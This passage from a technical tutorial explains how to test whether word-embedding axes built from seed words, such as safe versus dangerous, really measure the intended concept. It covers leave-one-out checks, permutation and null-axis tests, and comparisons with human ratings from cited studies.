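For facts about the world, pairs with random start words were slightly more parallel than the real pairs. The vectors for capital cities lie close together, so the differences from any set of words to the capitals end in the same region and point in similar directions. The soft-to-hard set's average of 0.169 is well above the 0 expected for completely random pairs, but meaningless pairs can also average this much when the words at one or both poles resemble one another.

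Fournier and colleagues tested whether it matters which words are paired by comparing the cosines among the real pairs with those among shuffled pairs. They calculated how often a cosine from the real pairs exceeded one from the shuffled pairs. This would be 50 percent if the pairing made no difference. The result was 85 percent for grammatical endings but only 56 percent for facts about the world. Most of the parallelism among factual pairs, such as countries and their capitals, therefore came from the separation between the two groups of words.

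A plain average does not depend on how the words are paired, so it measures only the difference between two groups. This is acceptable for many axes, but the user then needs to know what distinguishes the groups, which can't be learned from the pairing.

How words are paired affects an axis built with principal component analysis. In the *New York Times* vectors, Antoniak and Mimno found one dominant component for gender pairs such as *man* and *woman*, but none after they shuffled the partners. For social class pairs such as *richest* and *poorest*, the top component explained more variation with shuffled pairs than with the intended ones. Shuffling made no significant difference for lists of names. van der Togt and colleagues also found exceptions in which shuffled pairs did better. A dominant component is therefore weak evidence that the user paired the words correctly.

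### Leaving one word out

The seeds' built-in advantage disappears if the user scores each seed on an axis built without it. In the random example, the average score of a left-out seed falls from 0.32 to 0. Lucy and colleagues used this method to count the consistent axes among their 723 sets of adjectives. They counted an axis as consistent if, at each pole, the left-out adjectives' average cosine with the axis was on the correct side of zero.

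Many of the axes that passed did so narrowly. The average cosine was 0.101 for GloVe and 0.133 for the best version of BERT. The clearest failures in GloVe involved directions, such as *east*–*west* and *left-handed*–*right-handed*. Lucy and colleagues suggest that such concepts may be hard to learn from text alone. The BERT versions also performed poorly on *lower-class*–*upper-class*.

Some meaningless axes also pass this test. If random vectors replace the adjectives, each pole has an even chance of averaging above zero. The two results are slightly correlated because both depend on the similarity between the poles, so about 30 percent of random axes would count as consistent. With GloVe, 503 of 723 axes (70 percent) pass, well above that rate, but some of them may have passed by chance. A user testing a single axis can set a stricter requirement than a positive average, such as nearly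 all the left-out words landing on the correct side.

The test is also easy to pass when a pole is made of near-synonyms. If a user leaves out *murder*, it will still fall on the same side as the remaining words *manslaughter*, *felony* and *assault*, whatever the other pole contains. Inflected forms cause the same problem, since *soft* is likely to fall on the same side as *softer* and *softest*. Leaving out whole families of related words makes the test harder.

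### Simulated documents

Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, leave out half of the seeds at once. They call their measure the anchor reliability coefficient, because sociologists often call seed words anchors. Its purpose is to show how steadily an axis responds as a text contains more of the relevant words. The code in text2map works as follows for an axis with two poles:

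1. Split the seeds at each pole at random and build the axis from one half.
2. Make a series of artificial documents from the other half. The opening document contains only left-out seeds from one pole. Unrelated words replace these one at a time, and then left-out seeds from the opposite pole replace the unrelated words.
3. Score every document on the axis and fit a straight line to the scores. The slope is the result for this split.
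4. Repeat with 100 random splits and average the slopes.

If the seeds at each pole have nothing in common, the left-out half will not follow the axis and the slope should be near zero. The method also works for a concept with a single pole, where the documents shift gradually from seeds to unrelated words. Taylor and colleagues checked the coefficient against dictionaries from experts and crowd workers, and against social media posts that experts had labelled.

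The text2map documentation applies this test to *rest*, *rested*, *stay* and *stand* at one pole and *coming*, *embarked*, *fast* and *move* at the other. The output gives a slope of 0.213 and the contributions of individual words. *Rest* contributes more than twice as much as *stay*, so *stay* would be the word to reconsider.

The output also includes a t-test of whether the slope is greater than zero, with a t-statistic of 31. That figure overstates the evidence because the 100 runs are not independent. They reshuffle the same eight seeds and use the same two unrelated words, which the code draws once before the runs begin. Quadrupling the number of runs would roughly double the t-statistic without adding any new words. As with the 500 runs behind a TCAV score, the size of the effect matters more than its significance. The slope for random seed sets of the same size would be a fairer baseline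 than zero.

### Other training runs and other scoring rules

Even a good set of seeds gives unreliable scores if the vectors are unstable. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) tests this by training word2vec and GloVe repeatedly on the same texts, changing only the random numbers at the start. It measures agreement between the runs with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Most words and gender pairs scored above 0.6, which counts as moderate or better. For word2vec trained on Wikipedia, only 0.01 percent of the 10,000 common words tested fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1 percent of the full vocabulary. Rare words therefore need more caution, whether used as seeds or as test words.

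Changing the training text can also change the scores. For each collection, Antoniak and Mimno trained 20 sets of vectors, each on a random resample of the documents. Someone who trains vectors on a small collection can do the same and report how much the scores vary.

Scores were less consistent across scoring rules than across random seeds. The 2021 study compared three rules: the difference between a word's cosine similarities to the two words in a gender pair, such as *father* and *mother*; the word's projection onto the pair's difference vector; and the share of the word's neighbours that lean male or female. The intraclass correlation showed poor agreement between the rules for most words and most gender pairs. Scores from different rules still correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, so the rules may agree better on the order of words along the axis than on the size of each score.

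The study also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure in psychology of how well the items of a test agree. Alpha was above 0.7, the usual threshold, for most groups of test words and for the gender pairs taken together. It varied with the text used to train the vectors. For example, words for mathematics agreed well in vectors trained on a science forum but poorly in those trained on a history forum.

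Alpha also rises with the number of items. If the scores from any two seed pairs correlate at only 0.17, alpha is 0.62 for eight pairs and 0.80 for twenty. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) therefore adds a chance baseline. It replaces each survey question's vector with random numbers, calculates alpha, and repeats this 10,000 times. Earlier work had found that random vectors can do better than people expect.

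The reliability of an axis that scores people's answers also depends on the form of the answer. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) scores answers about depression and worry and reports split-half reliability, the agreement between scores from two halves of the material. One depression axis had a reliability of 0.89 when people selected words to describe themselves and 0.21 when they wrote a text.

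### A test with held-out words

A stronger test uses words that were not used to build the axis. The user lists safe and dangerous words before seeing any scores, builds the axis from the seeds, and then scores the listed words once. The listed words should not be inflections or close synonyms of the seeds, and each should clearly belong to one pole.

Independent raters can settle doubtful cases. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) used raters to screen 260 candidate seeds for a study of Chinese fitness communities. The candidates came from psychological theory and the communities' own language, and the study kept 232 that the raters judged relevant. The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82. Raters could screen a held-out list in the same way.

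Many studies show only the highest- and lowest-scoring words and let readers judge whether the axis separates the intended ones. The checklist for text-based measures in *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) counts a few selected examples as only a partial check of content. Such examples can't test separation, because the user picks them after seeing the scores.

The simplest summary is the share of pairs, each with one word from either pole, that the axis puts in the right order. Suppose three held-out safe words score 1.2, 0.8 and −0.1, and three dangerous words score 0.3, −0.5 and −1.1. The safe word scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the share is 89 percent. This share is the AUC, which An and colleagues used for their sentiment axes. It measures only whether safe words score above dangerous ones, so testing whether the axis also captures degrees of danger requires graded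 human ratings.

### How many held-out words a test needs

A permutation test checks whether luck could explain the result. It keeps the six scores fixed and reassigns the labels "safe" and "dangerous" in all 20 ways that put three words in each group. One arrangement gives nine correct pairs, and only the actual one gives eight. So 2 of the 20 arrangements do at least as well as the real labels, and the one-sided p-value is 0.10.

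Even a perfect result could not have had a p-value below 1/20, because the correct arrangement is always one of the 20. With five words per pole there are 252 arrangements, so the limit is 1/252. The table shows how quickly longer lists lower this limit. Its last column gives the smallest share of correctly ordered pairs that reaches a p-value of 0.05 or less.

| Held-out words per pole | Possible arrangements | Smallest p-value | Share needed for p ≤ 0.05 |
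|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 94% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 84% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 | 73% |

An axis with three words per pole fails the test if it gets even one pair wrong, but an axis with ten per pole can pass with more than a quarter of the pairs wrong. Reports should therefore always give the share of pairs the axis gets right alongside the p-value.

For long lists, a computer can try a random sample of arrangements. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), which tests what image models learn about words, uses the usual formula

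p = (r + 1)/(R + 1)

where R is the number of random arrangements and r is the number that score at least as high as the real one. The added 1 stands for the real arrangement. With 2,000 random arrangements the smallest possible value is about 0.0005. But drawing more arrangements can't get around the limit for short lists. With three words per pole and a perfect result, about one random draw in 20 simply reproduces the correct labels.

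A small p-value means the labels are related to the scores, but the relationship may come from something other than the concept. If the dangerous words are also rarer than the safe ones, an axis that follows word frequency will pass the test. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (2026) describes a similar failure in a test of whether one word has a wider range of meanings than another. Shuffling vectors between two words mixed their different average directions and made equally broad words appear to differ in breadth. Removing the difference in direction before shuffling cut these false positives by 32.5 percent.

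A user can restrict which held-out words swap labels during shuffling. The image-model study swapped category labels only among words of similar length, so that length could not explain the result. Swapping labels only among words of similar frequency would rule out frequency in the same way, but this works only if each frequency range contains words from both poles.

### Comparing the axis with null axes

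A permutation test also assumes that the held-out words are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the five safe words are all kinds of furniture and the five dangerous words are all kinds of snake. The words within each group lie close together, so almost any direction through the space will separate the two groups, and a random axis will put the furniture on the safe side about half the time. The permutation test would still give that result a p-value of 1/252.

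The user can detect this problem by building perhaps 1,000 null axes from random words, in the same way as the real axis, and calculating the share of pairs that each one orders correctly. The held-out words and their labels stay the same. If the real axis gets 84 percent and 30 null axes do at least as well, the p-value is 31/1,001, or about 0.03. In the example with furniture and snakes, about 500 of the 1,000 null axes would get a perfect score. The user can fix this by choosing held-out words from many topics, with safe and dangerous examples of each.

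A short word list is inadequate even when the axis is compared with null axes. If three safe and three dangerous words have unrelated vectors, about one random axis in 20 will rank all the dangerous words above all the safe ones.

The comparison depends on what the null axes are made from. In *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, Quigley (2026) calls a difference between word vectors and unstructured random numbers weak evidence. In one test, Quigley estimated how many dimensions the vectors fill in the neighbourhood of a typical word. The estimate was 26 to 27 for GloVe and word2vec, which both use 300 numbers per word, but random points with the same averages and covariances gave only 61 to 71. Much of the gap between 27 and 300 was therefore unrelated to how words group together.

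Quigley also retrained the models on text with the words in random order, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts. Most of the remaining difference in dimension disappeared, so that difference depended on which words occur together. But skip-gram trained on the shuffled text kept 91 percent of its excess over the matched random points on another measure, the overlap between neighbouring words' neighbourhoods. Having more overlap than random points with the same covariance was therefore not enough to attribute the excess to the contexts of words.

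For an axis, a user can build progressively harder null axes.

| Null axes built from | What they share with the real axis |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | Only the number of dimensions |
| Random words | The uneven spread of real word vectors |
| Random words as common as the seeds | Also the seeds' frequencies |
| Random words with their nearest neighbours | Tight groups of related words at each pole |
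| The seeds themselves, shuffled between the poles | The seeds' vocabulary and topic |

Shuffling five seeds per pole between the poles gives 252 possible arrangements, 25 of which exchange just one word from each pole. An axis built from one of these 25 keeps, on average, 60 percent of the original difference between the poles and may separate the held-out words quite well. Some high scores among shuffled axes are therefore normal, which makes the comparison stricter than it looks.

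The result may also depend on which seeds the user chose, which none of these comparisons tests. Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They compared several published sets of female seeds with the average vector of a set of unpleasant words. The sets gave similar results for reviews of romances but widely varying results for history and biography, so the scholar's answer depended on which set they used. Repeating the held-out test with a few independently written seed sets shows whether the result reflects the concept or one particular set.

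### Seeds that agree about the wrong concept

An axis can pass all of these tests and still have the wrong label. Suppose a user defines safety with *kitten*, *lamb*, *hamster* and *rabbit*, and danger with *tiger*, *wolf*, *crocodile* and *bear*. The difference vectors may well be parallel, and each left-out seed may fall on the correct side. The axis may also place held-out words such as *puppy* and *leopard* correctly, while most null axes do worse. But the safe animals are also smaller and tamer than the dangerous ones, so the test results would be the same if the axis measured size.

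The problem also occurs with published seeds. Antoniak and Mimno cite work in which seeds for gender produced a direction that represented age. They also found a list of words for domestic work that included *mom* and *mum*. Using that list to measure whether texts associate women with housework would build part of the association into the seeds. The words in such a list can have very similar representations, partly because they share the unwanted association.

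An axis meant to measure danger may measure size instead. Only words for which danger and size don't go together can reveal this mistake, such as *grenade*, which is small and dangerous, or *cow*, which is large and tame. Held-out words can't reveal it if the user chooses them with the same examples in mind that defined the axis.

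## Comparing an axis with human ratings, and fitting it to them

To test whether an axis captures degrees of danger, a user asks people to rate each word for danger and compares their ratings with the projection scores. The user can also use the ratings to help build the axis, by searching for the direction whose projection scores best match them.

### Correlation and rank accuracy

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the words come to a straight line when a user plots their scores against their ratings. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relationship and −1 for a perfect falling line. With xᵢ for the rating of word i, yᵢ for its score, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages, the formula is

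r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Rank accuracy is the share of word pairs that the axis puts in the same order as the ratings. Guessing gives 50 percent. Rank accuracy resembles the AUC, except that it compares all pairs of words rather than only pairs from opposite poles.

The two measures can disagree badly. In this invented example, higher numbers mean more danger.

| Word | Rating | Projection score |
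|---|---|---|
| *rabbit* | 10 | 4 |
| *sheep* | 20 | 3 |
| *horse* | 30 | 2 |
| *dog* | 40 | 1 |
| *tiger* | 100 | 20 |

The correlation is 0.89, although the axis ranks the first four animals in reverse order. Only the four pairs that include *tiger* are in the right order, so the rank accuracy is 4 out of 10, worse than guessing. Rank accuracy is less sensitive than correlation to one extreme word, but it ignores distance, so a pair rated 49 and 50 counts as much as a pair rated 5 and 95.

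With less lopsided data, one measure roughly predicts the other. If ratings and scores jointly follow a bell curve, then

rank accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.47 corresponds to a rank accuracy of 66 percent, so about one pair in three is in the wrong order.

### Animals by danger, cities by cost

In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for 52 pairs of a category and a property, such as animals and danger. The nine categories were animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. The 17 properties included size, temperature and religiosity.

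For each combination, 25 people rated between 34 and 50 words on a slider from 0 to 100. The ends of the slider were labeled with the seed words, such as *small*, *little* and *tiny* at one end and *large*, *big* and *huge* at the other. The axis was the average of the nine differences between the GloVe vectors of words at opposite ends. Grand and colleagues started with 56 combinations but dropped four, including clothing by size, because the raters hardly agreed.

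The median correlation was 0.47, and the median rank accuracy was 65 percent. In 32 of the 52 combinations, both measures were significantly better than when the researchers shuffled the scores among the words. The table shows the correlations for six of the properties.

| Property | Correlation with ratings, by category |
|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
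| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Wealth | names 0.53, professions 0.53, states 0.52, sports 0.43, clothing 0.37 |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
| Cost | states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

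Gender, danger and wealth passed in every category, and cost passed in none. The results for size and intelligence depended on the category. The size axis orders animals fairly well but is almost useless for cities, so a user who has validated an axis on one kind of word can't assume that it works on another.

Success with one property doesn't guarantee success with a closely related one. Large animals are generally heavy, yet the correlation with human ratings of animals' weight was only 0.07. This may be because words for weight, such as *light* and *heavy*, have many other uses.

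Disagreement among the raters explains little of the failure. Grand and colleagues split the raters of each combination into two halves and compared the halves' average ratings. The median correlation between halves was 0.94, and the median rank accuracy was 88 percent. These figures estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best result possible given the raters' inconsistency. The axes matched the ratings only somewhat better for combinations with more consistent raters.

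Dividing by the ceiling raised the median correlation to 0.52 and the median rank accuracy to 74 percent. The accuracy figure looks better than it is, because random guessing would score 50/88, or 57 percent, after the same division. A fairer measure is how much of the distance from guessing to the ceiling the typical axis covers, which is (65 − 50)/(88 − 50), or 0.39.

Extreme words accounted for only part of the agreement between the axes and human ratings. When Grand and colleagues removed the ten most extreme words from each of the 32 successful combinations, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The raters also agreed less with each other about the remaining words. Projecting onto only one pole gave a median correlation of 0.06 across all 52 combinations, which supports subtracting one pole from the other.

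As with held-out words, related words can make a shuffling test too easy to pass. For example, people rate the wetness of animals almost as a yes-or-no question, so any direction that separates sea animals from land animals might correlate with the ratings nearly as well as the axis does (0.79).

### Cultural surveys, and the spread of the ratings

Sociologists use axes to study associations that have no correct answer, such as whether steak is upper class. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items on class, gender and race. The items included foods, sports, vehicles, music genres and occupations. The table shows the correlations between the average ratings and the axis scores in three sets of vectors.

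| Vectors | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, phrases from Google Books | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| word2vec, Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GloVe, web pages | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The choice of vectors hardly affects the result for class but strongly affects the result for race. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that books, many of them technical, may carry fewer racial associations than news. They also converted the book text to lower case, which left five seed pairs for race instead of seven. Seeds such as *black* and *white* also bring in associations with colour.

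For a historical test, they used a survey from the 1950s in which 30 college students rated hundreds of common words on 20 scales. They trained vectors on books from the same decade and compared them with the ratings for 349 words. The correlation was positive on all 20 scales and exceeded 0.60 on six, including *good*–*bad* and *kind*–*cruel*. It tended to be lower on scales such as *rounded*–*angular*, where the students had placed most words near the middle.

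A narrow spread of ratings lowers the correlation even if the axis is equally precise. Suppose each score equals the word's rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the ratings have a standard deviation of s, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + 10²)

The correlation is 0.89 when s is 20 and 0.45 when s is 5, so a low correlation may mean that the chosen words differ little on the concept.

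Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, found the same pattern in beliefs about people described by labels such as *doctor*, *toddler* and *thug*. They had 247 people rate 57 of these labels on 17 dimensions, including age, gender, goodness, strength and association with five racial or ethnic groups. They also used data from three earlier surveys, and tried twelve sets of vectors with several choices of seeds and scoring formulas.

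The average correlation over all these combinations was only 0.32. The choice of vectors could lower it by as much as 0.35, while seeds and formulas usually mattered less. One exception was a gender axis built from the words printed on the survey scale, which had a correlation about 0.5 lower than one built from *she* and *he*. The correlation varied most with the dimension being measured. Axes recovered a dimension better when its average ratings were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two.

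This helps to explain why the axes recovered gender well and race poorly. The list contained many labels that differ sharply in gender, such as *mother* and *son*. Joseph and Morgan note that a list of labels with strong racial associations and weak gender associations might have reversed the result. The result therefore depends partly on the choice of labels, and it doesn't show that vectors in general contain more information about gender than about race.

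They also tested how well an axis places individual labels. For *boy* on the age axis, for instance, they took the labels that people had clearly rated as older or younger than *boy* and counted how many fell on the correct side of it. On average across these tests, 74.9 percent did. This figure is somewhat optimistic because they had used the same ratings to pick the best method for each dimension.

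Accuracy was nearly perfect for the labels people had rated most extreme, but much less predictable near the middle. The axis for association with Black Americans ordered *thug* and *criminal* relative to every other label as the human raters had, but it did worse with *liberal*. An axis therefore supports a claim about a word at the far end of a scale better than a claim about two words near the centre.

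### Word frequency as a baseline

Word frequency can make an axis match human ratings, just as it can make one separate held-out words. For example, people tend to rate rare words as more complex.

Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tested how well word frequency alone predicts human ratings. They ranked words by their frequency in a large collection of text and compared the ranking with ratings of complexity and formality, and with Grand and colleagues' ratings of objects. The table shows the rank accuracy in percent, with results for seed axes in the last three columns.

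| Ratings | Frequency | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 65 | 74 | 69 | 74 |
| Formality | 63 | 73 | 64 | 67 |
| Properties of objects | 58 | 64 | 64 | 57 |

The BERT axis for formality beats frequency by only one point, though it looks useful when compared with guessing. The RoBERTa axes for objects do slightly worse than frequency. A user who compares an axis only with guessing, which scores 50 percent, will therefore overestimate what the seeds have contributed. Erk and Apidianaki say it is unclear what frequency has to do with properties such as size and danger.

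### Fitting an axis to ratings

If seeds give a poor axis, a user can look for a better one with the help of the ratings. Suppose people rate *dolphin* at 2.1 for danger and *tiger* at 4.9. Erk and Apidianaki look for an axis f on which each word's dot product is close to a multiple of its rating plus a constant. For words with vectors wᵢ and ratings yᵢ, they minimise the loss

J₁ = Σ (wᵢ · f − c yᵢ − b)²

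Here c and b convert the scale of the ratings to the scale of the axis. The loss is 0 if every word's position on the axis equals its converted rating, and it grows with the square of each error.

To bring in the seeds, they add a second loss that penalises f for pointing away from the ordinary seed axis, d:

J₂ = 1 − cos(d, f)

The combined loss is αJ₁ + (1 − α)J₂, where α is between 0 and 1. Low values of α worked well. The full version of the method also adds the seed words to the list of rated words and gives them invented ratings just beyond the most extreme real ones.

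Erk and Apidianaki tested the method on the ratings from Grand and colleagues using cross-validation. They divided the words of each category into five parts, fitted the axis to four of them, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. These are the average rank accuracies for GloVe:

| Information used to build the axis | Rank accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
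| Seeds only | 64 |
| Ratings only | 54 |
| Ratings and seed words | 53 |
| Ratings and seed axis | 65 |
| Ratings, seed words and seed axis | 80 |

Ratings alone did worse than word frequency, but ratings together with both kinds of seed information reached 80 percent accuracy. The full method did better than the seeds alone in all 50 combinations that Erk and Apidianaki had not used for tuning. The gain averaged 27.3 points in the 20 percent of combinations where the seeds had done worst and 1.7 points in the 20 percent where they had done best. Accuracy rose from 46 to 83 percent for states by cost but stayed at 87 percent for names by gender.

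The seed axis for size placed *ant* above *dog*, and the seed axis for wealth rated *tights* and *stockings* too high. Fitting the axes to human ratings improved these rankings, but the fitted axes still placed *ant* above *hamster* and rated *hat* too high for wealth.

The full method did no better than the seeds alone for complexity and formality in GloVe. Erk and Apidianaki suggest this is because the seeds already worked well there.

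### Why ratings alone can fit anything

Fitting an axis to ratings alone fails because the ratings can leave part of the axis undetermined. Suppose each word is represented by three numbers, and people have rated the word at (1, 0, 0) as 1 and the word at (0, 1, 0) as 2. The axis (1, 2, t) has dot products of 1 and 2 with these words for any t. A new word at (0, 0, 1) has a dot product of t, so its score could be anything. If the search starts with a random vector and improves it step by step, t keeps its random starting value because it doesn't affect the loss.

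An axis can fit wrong ratings just as well. If the two ratings are swapped, the axis (2, 1, t) fits them perfectly. In general, an axis in a 300-dimensional space can match any ratings of up to 300 words, provided that no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others. The categories in these tests had at most 50 words.

Erk and Apidianaki demonstrated this with the real ratings. They fitted axes to all the words in each category and got a perfect fit every time. They got the same result after scrambling the ratings among the words, which made the ratings meaningless. A good fit to the words used for fitting is therefore no evidence that an axis means anything.

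This also limits the use of fitted axes to detect mistakes in labels. Ehara (2025), in *Measuring the Semantic Consistency of Ordinal Annotations via Text Embedding Spaces*, gives a method that is guaranteed to find the direction that best matches ordered labels such as beginner, intermediate and advanced, and detecting mistakes is one of its uses. But a mistake can stand out only if the axis can't fit it, which requires more texts than dimensions or some other restriction on the axis.

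A shortage of words can't fully explain the poor results from ratings alone. The complexity and formality tests each had more than 900 words for fitting and only 300 GloVe dimensions, yet ratings alone reached just 59 and 53 percent. The loss may be part of the cause. If the search adjusts c and b along with f, it can reduce J₁ by shrinking all three toward zero, without improving the order of the words.

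### A loss based on order

Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025), in *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, replaced this loss with one that considers only the order of the words. For two words a and b, where people rated b clearly higher, the penalty is

max(0, d − (score of b − score of a))

The margin d is the minimum amount by which b should outscore the other item. Suppose d is 0.2 and people rate *tiger* as more dangerous than *dolphin*. If *tiger* scores 0.5 higher, there is no penalty. If it scores only 0.1 higher, the penalty is 0.1. If *dolphin* scores 0.3 higher, the penalty is 0.5. Shrinking the axis to zero no longer helps, because every pair would then have a penalty of 0.2.

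Neu and colleagues compared the methods on Grand and colleagues' ratings, again with five-fold cross-validation but with GloVe vectors trained on different text. They measured rank accuracy in two ways. The first measure counts only pairs of held-out words. The second, extended measure, which Erk and Apidianaki introduced and used for all their results, also counts pairs with one held-out word and one word from the fitting set.

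| Method | Held-out pairs only (percent) | Extended measure (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Erk and Apidianaki's method, with seeds | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| Ranking loss, without seeds | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The ranking loss did as well without seeds as the older method did with them. The same 50 or fewer words were too few for one loss but enough for another. Many axes fit the ratings, and the loss affects which one the search finds.

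### What the extended measure adds

Fitting improved accuracy by about 7 points on held-out pairs and by more than twice as much on the extended measure. With 50 words, each round of cross-validation fits the axis to 40 and holds out 10. This gives 45 pairs of held-out words and 400 mixed pairs, each with one held-out word and one word used for fitting, so mixed pairs make up 90 percent of the extended measure.

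A fitted axis has an advantage on mixed pairs, which contain one fitting word and one new word, because it has already put the fitting words in the right order. Suppose an axis orders the 40 fitting words perfectly but has learned nothing about new words, and gives each new word a score in the middle. If people rated a new word near the top, the axis correctly places it above the lower half of the fitting words but wrongly places it below nearly all of the upper half. If a new word belongs in the middle, the axis orders it correctly against almost every fitting word. Averaged over all possible positions of the new word, the axis orders 75 percent of mixed pairs correctly.

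If guesses decide the 45 held-out pairs, the extended accuracy of this axis is

(0.5 × 45 + 0.75 × 400) / 445 = 72 percent

The figure is 65 percent when new words are scattered at random over the range of the fitting words. So the natural baseline for a fitted axis on the extended measure can be between 65 and 72 percent, while the baseline for a seed axis remains 50 percent.

In the earlier results, therefore, an axis whose seeds did no better than guessing could gain more than 20 points on the extended measure without any improvement on new words, while an axis whose seeds already scored 85 percent could not gain that much. Erk and Apidianaki's finding that ratings help most where seeds are worst may be true, but the measure would produce much of that pattern by itself.

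The size of their errors supports the same conclusion. They had standardised the ratings to a variance of 1, so predicting the average rating for every word would give a mean squared error of about 1. With GloVe, the full method had an error of 0.7, a modest improvement. With BERT and RoBERTa, the errors were 2.0 and 1.9, worse than predicting the average, although the extended accuracies were 71 and 69 percent.

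The same reasoning explains why an axis fitted to ratings alone scored only 54 percent, despite matching the ratings of the words used for fitting perfectly. Its error was 113, so a typical prediction was about ten standard deviations off. New words landed far above or far below all the fitting words, and a word in such a position is on the correct side of only half of them on average.

The advantage disappears when there are enough ratings. Neu and colleagues also fitted axes to ratings of 1,200 nouns on aspects of animacy, such as whether a thing can think or is likely to move. Each round used 960 words for fitting, far more than the 300 dimensions. Accuracy was 76 to 81 percent on held-out pairs and 77 to 81 percent on the extended measure. A large gap between the two measures is therefore a sign that the axis has overfitted its training words.

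The extended measure is useful to someone who has ratings for 40 animals and wants to place a forty-first among them, because that task depends on mixed pairs. Held-out pairs are a better test of whether the axis has captured the concept.

An axis that fits one kind of word well may not work for another. Neu and colleagues fitted axes to nouns, and these correlated at 0.74 to 0.81 with the ratings of held-out nouns. They then applied the axes to 138 verbs and compared the scores with ratings of how intentional each action is. The axes for the mental aspects of animacy correlated with these ratings at only 0.19 to 0.29, and the axes for the physical aspects did not correlate significantly.

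### When ratings are a poor standard

Whether ratings are the right standard depends on what the user wants to measure. Erk and Apidianaki point out that psychologists who study what people know or believe can treat ratings as the target, while social scientists often have to treat the raters' biases as part of the problem. If most people overrate the danger of sharks, an axis that matches their ratings also places sharks too high, and fitting the axis to those ratings builds in the error. Averaging also hides legitimate disagreement, because a word that half the raters score 0 and half score 100 gets the same average as one that everybody scores 50.

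Abstract properties are harder to rate. Linguists call a verb telic if it describes an event with a natural endpoint, as *freeze* does and *play* does not. Neu and colleagues found that existing telicity ratings of single verbs appeared unreliable, and that raters disagreed more on telicity than on almost any other property.

The main reason is probably that raters saw the verbs without context. *Roll* has no endpoint by itself, but *roll downstairs* does. In another dataset, raters judged whole events and were confident in their answers, but 39 percent of the verbs got different answers in different sentences. A rater who sees only the verb has to guess which use the researcher means. Neu and colleagues found that their seed axes predicted the verbs' grammatical behaviour better than the ratings did, though they had chosen the seeds to fit that behaviour.

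Ratings can also come from the wrong people. Someone who trains vectors on newspapers to study how the papers portray an ethnic group wants to know what the articles convey to readers. Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* that agreement with a national survey doesn't show this. If the newspapers' portrayal differs from what the public believes, an accurate measure should disagree with the survey.

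Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of articles and report an overall impression, so Müller and colleagues tested a small part of the process with an experiment. They chose sets of sentences they expected to convey particular associations with a group. They removed all other mentions of the group from the articles, inserted one set, and measured the resulting associations in the vectors. Survey participants then read shorter versions of the same sets and reported their impressions of the group. The impressions matched the measurements across the experimental conditions. This result applies only to this measure and these news texts, but other users could run the same kind of experiment.

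In specialised subjects, both the general public and general-purpose models may miss the relevant distinctions. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) asked two panels of six experts to arrange sets of 20 policy statements on a flat surface, with similar statements close together. They checked how often 32 embedding models agreed with the experts about which of two statements was closer to a third. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the best models fell 16 to 27 points short of the experts' agreement with one another.

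In one case, Danish experts placed a complaint about heavy central regulation near the statement that revising the Budget Law takes too long, because that law is a form of central regulation. The best model put the complaint closer to a statement about social inequality. Rystrøm and colleagues tested overall similarity, which combines every way two statements can be alike. A single axis might still separate central regulation from inequality in the same model. To test this, a user would need experts to rate held-out statements on central regulation, since raters who don't know what the Budget Law does could make the same mistake as the model.

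## Telling the intended concept from a correlated one

An axis from cruel to kind can place held-out words correctly and agree with people's ratings of kindness, yet mostly measure how good or bad things are. Kind things are usually good and cruel things are usually bad, so an axis that measured only goodness would pass many of the same tests.

Suppose ratings of kindness and goodness correlate at 0.8 across a list of words, and an axis correlates with goodness at 0.7. If the axis is related to kindness only through goodness, its correlation with kindness is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. That is higher than the median correlation of 0.47 that Grand and colleagues found between their axes and the properties those axes were built to measure.

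### Evaluation, potency and activity

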